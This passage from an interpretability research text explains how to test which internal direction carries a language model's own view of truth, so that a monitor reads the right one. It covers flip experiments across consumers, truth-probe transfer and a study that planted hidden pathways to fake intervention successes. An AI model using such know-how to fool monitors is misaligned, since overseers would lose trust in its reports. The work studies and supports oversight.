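Each $P$ is the model's average probability for the target route, and the control is the same kind of push as in the consumer effect. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Goal | Target route | Control push | Flip | Edited records | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry early | Ring road | 10% | 50% | 90% | 0.5 |
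| Lorry late | Bridge | 5% | 40% | 75% | 0.5 |

The flip moves the choice halfway to the target under both goals, even though the targets are different routes. If the direction only made the ring road more attractive, the movement would be positive in the first row and zero or negative in the second.

Agents usually act more than once and see the results of earlier actions. If the model sends one lorry round the ring road and then reads new toll records, it may well return to the bridge, and an average over the whole task would make the flip look weaker than it was. The experimenter should score the first action that depends on the claim, which the model takes before seeing that action's results.

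## Choosing between candidates from the pattern of effects

A candidate's effect on one consumer rarely shows what the candidate represents. For example, a feature for the drivers' opinion and a feature for the state of the bridge could both change a lorry's route. The experimenter learns more by flipping each candidate, measuring the consumer effect (with its controls) on several consumers, and comparing the two sets of results.

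### A worked example

Take again the notice "The bridge is closed today", which the drivers believe and the toll records contradict. The experimenter tests five consumers, each in a separate run:

- *Report.* Is the bridge closed?
- *Reasoning.* A port with six gates opens gate 4 when the bridge is closed and gate 2 when it is open. Which gate is open now?
- *Forecast of an outcome.* How many vehicles will the toll counter record in the next hour?
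- *Forecast of human text.* What will a driver write to a customer who asks about the bridge?
- *Action.* Which route should the lorry take?

To scale the effects, she makes two separate edits to the prompt, one to the toll records and one to what the drivers have heard. For each consumer, she divides the effects by the effect of whichever edit changes it more. If the report changes with what the drivers have heard but not with the toll records, it follows the drivers' opinion, and the flips then show which direction carries that opinion. She scores the report against the verdict the model gives when undisturbed, because that verdict may be false.

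Suppose she does this for 200 items of the same kind and gets the following consumer effects. All the figures are invented.

| Consumer | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Reasoning | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Forecast of an outcome | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Forecast of human text | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Action | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Candidate A changes the model's reasoning, its forecasts of outcomes and its actions, but barely affects its reports or its forecasts of what people write. We would expect this pattern from a world-model feature. Candidate B shows the opposite pattern, which fits a human-simulation feature. A monitor should therefore read A, although we would have picked B if we had tested only the effects on the model's reports.

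We can use the forecast of human text to distinguish a human-simulation feature from one that only drives reports. If B had an effect of 0.70 on the report but only 0.05 on the forecast of the drivers' messages, we could conclude that it drives reports, but not that it represents anybody's opinion. It might, for instance, carry the answer that raters rewarded in training.

With 200 items, the difference between two effects has a standard error of about 0.09. The gap of 0.30 between A and B on actions is more than three times that, but the difference between 0.05 and 0.10 is within the noise. A's effects are well below 1, but if replacing all the activations at those tokens has an effect of only 0.55 on reasoning, A still accounts for nearly all the information that passes through them.

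Other combinations lead to other verdicts:

| A changes | B changes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, outcome forecasts, actions | Reports, forecasts of human text | A is the world-model feature and B the human-simulation feature |
| Reasoning, outcome forecasts, actions | Reports only | A is the world-model feature; B drives reports, but its meaning is unknown |
| Reports, reasoning, outcome forecasts, actions | Forecasts of human text only | A is the world-model feature, and the model also reports from it; B is the human-simulation feature |
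| All five | All five | None |
| Reports only | Reports only | None |
| All five in some domains | All five in other domains | Neither is the model's view in general |
| Nothing | Nothing | None, and the flips probably failed |

### Patterns that settle nothing

Suppose every effect of both candidates lies between 0.35 and 0.50. The two directions may overlap, or the candidates may agree on the test items. To address both possibilities, she can repeat the test on items where the candidates disagree and move only the part of each direction that is orthogonal to the other. The model may also treat human opinion as evidence, which is sensible, since a bridge that ten drivers believe is closed is more likely to be closed. To test this, she can add to the prompt that the drivers have only read the notice and that none has been near the bridge. If the model does treat opinion as evidence, B's effect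 on the route should shrink, while its effect on the drivers' messages should stay the same.

Suppose that A and B have effects of 0.70 and 0.60 on the report and no more than 0.05 on anything else. Both may be features that drive the report, while the model's own view is stored in some other form. If replacing all the activations at those tokens changes the route, the tokens carry relevant information that neither candidate captures. The experimenter should then look for a third candidate, such as the average difference between runs with and without recent crossings. If the route doesn't change, she has been intervening in the wrong place, or on a kind of task where activation edits are weak, as they were for the grid-playing agent in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*.

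The easiest pattern to miss appears only when the researcher separates the results by domain. Suppose A has an effect of 0.45 on actions in logistics and 0.05 in medicine, while B has effects of 0.05 and 0.40. The averages, 0.25 and about 0.23, wrongly suggest that the model makes moderate use of both candidates in both domains, when its actions depend mainly on A in logistics and on B in medicine.

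### General and domain-specific truth directions

There is good reason to expect this pattern, because Ying and colleagues found that general and narrow truth directions coexist in one model. Their method builds on a procedure that fits a probe, removes the component of every activation along the probe's direction, and fits another probe to what is left, repeating this to produce a series of directions at right angles to one another. They ran it in stages, fitting probes on all domains together to get general directions, then on groups of related domains, and finally, within what remained, on one domain at a time. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on insider trading. Most of the narrow directions were accurate in their own domain and close to chance in the others.

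A general direction of this kind need not be a feature that the model uses. For example, if true and false statements differ along (1, 0) in one domain and along (0, 1) in another, a probe fitted on both finds roughly (0.71, 0.71). That direction separates true from false statements in both domains, although no single feature covers both. Ying and colleagues suggest that their steering results might have a similar explanation, in which the general directions are blends of narrow ones and only the narrow ones affect the output.

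In the steering experiment, the narrow directions slightly widened the gap in log-probability between right and wrong answers, and the general direction slightly narrowed it. The effects were larger when the model was already confident of the right answer (about +0.10 for the narrow directions and −0.11 for the general one) and very small when it favoured the wrong one, so steering strengthened or weakened existing answers but rarely reversed them. The narrow directions mainly made wrong answers less likely, while the general direction made both right and wrong answers more likely, especially wrong ones. The narrow direction for sycophancy was an exception and did even worse than the general one.

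These results are weak evidence about use, because the only consumer they test is the probability of an answer. But they count against the idea that every consumer uses the same direction in every domain. If a general direction is a blend of two domains' directions, a step of length 1 along it moves each domain's own reading by only 0.71 in the example above. An experimenter would see moderate effects in both domains and might mistake the blend for a single feature. To check, she can flip the direction fitted on logistics while the model works on medicine. This should clearly harm its performance if the two domains share a feature, and have very little effect if they don't.

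Ying and colleagues also erased everything that a linear probe could use to predict truth in one domain, then refitted probes for the other domains. The new probes still worked perfectly in their own domains, but they now transferred to some domains and failed completely on others. In a simple model of these failures, most of the truth information lies in directions shared by three to six domains, and little lies in directions that serve all domains or only one. The most realistic hope may therefore be to find a few directions, each covering a group of related domains.

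Other work reports that truth directions transfer badly. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) computed a direction for each task from 50 labelled examples and found that these directions were almost at right angles to each other. Cho and colleagues found that probes fitted on one dataset had AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on others, but that probes fitted on several datasets together reached 0.73 to 0.91.

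However, a right angle between two directions is poor evidence that they represent separate features. In the 70-billion-parameter model that Ying and colleagues studied, the ordinary cosine between most pairs of directions was near zero. This was true even for definitions and empirical facts, although a probe fitted on one scored 0.99 on the other. Activations hardly vary along most of the model's 8,192 dimensions, so differences between two directions along those dimensions affect the cosine but not the classification. A cosine that weights each dimension by how much the activations vary along it explained 98% of the differences in transfer between pairs of domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

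The choice of layer can also make domains appear to differ. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. True and false versions became separable only in late layers, as they did for sums. With two cities they became separable early, presumably because the model can compare two facts without counting. A flip in an early layer might therefore affect actions that depend on simple facts but not those that depend on a count, only because the model has not yet computed the count. The experimenter should choose the layer separately for each domain before concluding that a candidate is narrow.

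### Comparison with trusted labels

The wider test takes a lot of work, and a few trusted labels may serve the same purpose. Under Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by how many times as likely the evidence is under one hypothesis as under the other. Suppose the experimenter starts with even odds on whether A or B carries the model's own view. If the pattern she observes is four times as likely when A carries it as when B does, the odds become 4 to 1 in favor of A, a probability of 0.8.

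Suppose she instead phones the toll office, which is right 80% of the time, about one item on which A and B disagree. Assume that whichever candidate carries the model's view is correct on this item. The office then agrees with A 80% of the time if A carries the model's view, and 20% of the time if B does. The ratio is again 4, so one answer in A's favour gives a probability of 0.8, the same as the whole test. A second, independent label in A's favour would raise the odds to 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94.

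The model's view may be wrong. If it is correct on only 90% of such items, the office agrees with A with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 when A carries the view, and with probability 0.26 when B does, so one label gives 0.74 instead of 0.8. A worse problem is that disagreement items are, by design, ones people get wrong. A labeller who is right 80% of the time in general may be right only 30% of the time on these, and would then usually favour B when A is correct.

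More candidates also make it harder to identify the right one. Burns guessed that there would be two to eight. If eight are equally likely at the start, evidence that is four times as likely under one candidate as under each of the others raises that candidate's probability to 4/11, or 0.36. Three independent pieces of such evidence would raise it to 64/71, or 0.90. The results for the five consumers aren't five independent pieces, because a faulty flip would distort all of them.

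An experimenter who can get reliable labels should therefore use them first. She can run a line of Python to see whether it sells two tickets or three, which shows which candidate is right about that line. Even fitting a direction may take few labels. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, Cho and colleagues reached 90% of the full-data score with 25 labelled examples.

An outcome that can be checked often also labels a claim as true or false. For example, a thermometer reading of 78°C can score a forecast and also show that the note about swapped flasks was false. The test by use adds more when one outcome depends on many claims. A chemist may be able to measure the yield of a synthesis that a model planned but not check the model's claims about each intermediate compound. A good yield doesn't show that any one claim is true, but it suggests that most of the estimates behind the plan were right.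 She can flip a candidate direction at each claim to find out whether the plan depended on that direction.

Labels show which candidate is accurate, but not which one the model uses. They also can't distinguish the model's own view from its estimate of what the most careful human checker would say, because the two agree on every item that the checker can label correctly. The test is worth running on questions that the checker can't answer, provided that some outcome still depends on the answer.

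### False verdicts

An intervention can flip a model's answer for the wrong reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) studied this by planting hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The models had to choose between "is" and "are", or between "he" and "she". Each pathway is a set of units in a later layer that stay inactive on all the ordinary test prompts but push the answer one way when an intervention takes the activations outside their normal range. Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off, so they knew whether each successful intervention depended on them.

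On the pronoun task, two common measures of how far edited activations lie from normal ones did worse than guessing at detecting false successes in every model (AUROC 0.21 to 0.46). These false successes, which worked through a planted pathway, tended to lie closer to normal activations. Liu and Chen instead propose rerunning the model while holding each later unit within the range it has in ordinary runs that give the same answer, then measuring how much of the preference for that answer disappears. This check detected false successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted units left their normal ranges. When each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, its AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Projecting the activations onto nearby normal ones first helped in most of these cases.

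Interventions optimised to change the answer are the most prone to this error. On the pronoun task, when planted pathways were present during optimisation, 81 to 100% of one such method's successes came mostly from those pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes depended on units outside their normal range. In an unmodified Qwen model, the figure was about 30% for one restricted version of the method on the choice between "is" and "are". Experimenters should therefore derive their directions from labelled statements instead of searching for the direction that changes the consumer most.

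An experimenter can also make the opposite error, dismissing a feature that the model does use because they steered along a probe, which is often a poor steering direction. Sadeghi and Becker checked this for truthfulness and sentiment at ten depths in three models. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the best steering directions were at least as close to the difference of means as the best probes were.

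The table lists these errors along with others that can affect the comparison.

| False verdict | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model seems to use a direction that it never uses in normal work | The effect vanishes when later units stay in their normal ranges, or starts only at very large doses | Fix the direction in advance from labelled statements, and check downstream |
| A feature that the model uses seems idle | Steering along the probe does nothing, but steering along the difference of means does | Read with the probe and move the difference of means |
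| One of several copies seems idle | Flipping all the copies together does much more harm | Flip them together |
| A human-simulation feature passes for the model's own view | The harm disappears, or success rises, on items that people get wrong | Use disagreement items and outcomes that don't depend on opinion |
| A report-driving feature seems to drive reasoning or actions | The effect disappears when the model writes no verdict | Ask for the answer directly, or fix the written reasoning |
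| The narrator's view passes for the model's own | The effect disappears for outcomes that no author decided | Add items such as program runs |
| A candidate seems idle because the model can't do the task | Changing the fact in the prompt barely changes success either | Drop that consumer |
| A narrow feature passes for a general one | The effect differs between domains | Report each domain separately, with its own layer |

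### Validation on models with a known answer

Nobody knows which direction carries an ordinary model's own view, so we can't tell how often the test is right by running it on ordinary models. Researchers can instead build models in which they know part of the answer.

Mallen and colleagues created "quirky" models by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 tasks to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to follow a plausible but wrong rule when it contains "Bob". In addition problems, for example, Bob's rule accepts a result only if it equals the correct sum with the first digit raised by one, so "37 + 15 = 62" is true under this rule. The two rules give different answers on many items, so the correct answer and Bob's answer are two candidates with known meanings.

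They fitted probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. They measured how much of the gap between a floor and a ceiling each probe recovered. The floor is a probe for Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is a probe for the correct labels in Alice's prompts, both read at the last layer. The best method recovered 89% of the gap. When the probe was also trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones, it recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. Probes for Bob's answer also tracked it in Alice's prompts, so both candidates seem to be readable whichever name appears in the prompt.

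In later layers, however, some probes fitted on Alice's prompts began to follow the model's output on Bob's prompts. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend the earliest layer at which a probe reaches 95% of its best performance above chance. They could use labels to find where generalisation broke down, but researchers studying ordinary models often can't.

They also ran a causal test, in which they reflected the activations so that the reading along a direction moved to the opposite side of its average:

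$$h' = h - 2\,[w \cdot (h - \mu)]\,w$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation and $w$ has length 1. If the average reading is 7, a reading of 9 becomes 5. The difference of means changed the models' answers much more than two other kinds of probe did, but its effect was fairly small in the middle layers, where it was best at reading the correct answer in Bob's prompts. The experiment measured only the effect on the models' answers. It therefore supports using quirky models to check methods for reading a truth direction and choosing how to move activations along it, but not yet to check whether a model's reasoning, predictions and actions all depend on that direction.

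A researcher could extend the test by training a model to give Bob's verdict whenever "Bob" appears, but to pack the right number of items into boxes whoever's name appears. With 37 red and 15 blue items, the model would call "37 + 15 = 62" true when Bob's name appears and still pack 52. The verdict should then depend on the direction for Bob's answer, and the packing on the direction for the correct answer.

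Such training determines what the model does, but not how it computes it. The model might work out Bob's answer by changing the correct one, or it might count the items for the packing without evaluating any sentence. The training method can also matter. Probes recovered more of the gap after light fine-tuning, which adds a small number of new weights, than after full fine-tuning (76% against 69% for the best method). Liu and Chen's approach is more reliable because they wrote the pathway themselves and could switch it off. A researcher could plant a unit that reads one chosen direction and changes only the report. If the test then showed a larger consumer effect of that direction on actions than before the planting, the test would be wrong.

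Mallen and colleagues also point out that a real model might always rely on something that isn't the truth but matches it on every question people can check. Their models don't reproduce this case, because the answers they learned to give for Alice really do track the truth.

More recent purpose-built models differ in what they learned about the world. *Social Priors* (2026) fine-tuned models on different descriptions of the world and read them all with a single truth probe, fitted on the original Qwen3-32B and then frozen. The probe still worked after fine-tuning, scoring between 0.94 and 1.00 on 200 ordinary true and false statements in each of the 15 models, so a researcher could use the same direction to compare them. The probe is less reliable when it must reject nearly all false statements. At a threshold that accepts 1% of false statements, it accepted only half of the true ones in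 the typical model.

With enough models of this sort, a researcher could measure the factor of four assumed in the comparison with labels. Suppose she builds ten models in which A carries the view behind correct work and ten in which B does. If the pattern that favours A appears in eight of the first group and two of the second, it is four times as common when A is the right answer. But with ten models in each group, the 95% interval for this ratio runs from about 1.1 to 14. If she starts from even odds, the probability that A is right could be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.93, and she would need many more models to narrow that range. She would also have to assume that ordinary models resemble the ones she built.

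### The state of the evidence for the whole test

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have compared rival truth directions across all five consumers. Ying and colleagues come closest in the number of directions, with one general and 14 narrow, but they tested only the probability of an answer. Jayabahu compared two directions designed to give conflicting readings, but also tested only the model's answer. The Schouten experiment with school science premises came closer to testing reasoning, but it measured the result with a probe.

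*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares two consumers, written reasoning and direct answering, by intervening on the same set of features in each. The effects were similar, which is less surprising because both consumers used these features. The features also had nothing to do with truth. Still, the experiment shows that researchers can run one intervention on two consumers and put the effects on a common scale.

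The parts of the test have uneven support, with plenty of evidence on reports. For forecasts of outcomes, the best evidence comes from editing the board represented inside Othello-GPT, where there is no human opinion to confuse with the truth. For actions, the existing interventions mostly had weak effects and did not target a truth direction. The quirky arithmetic models may be the most practical place to try all the parts together, because Mallen and colleagues released the models and datasets, the correct answers are easy to compute, and the two candidates already disagree.
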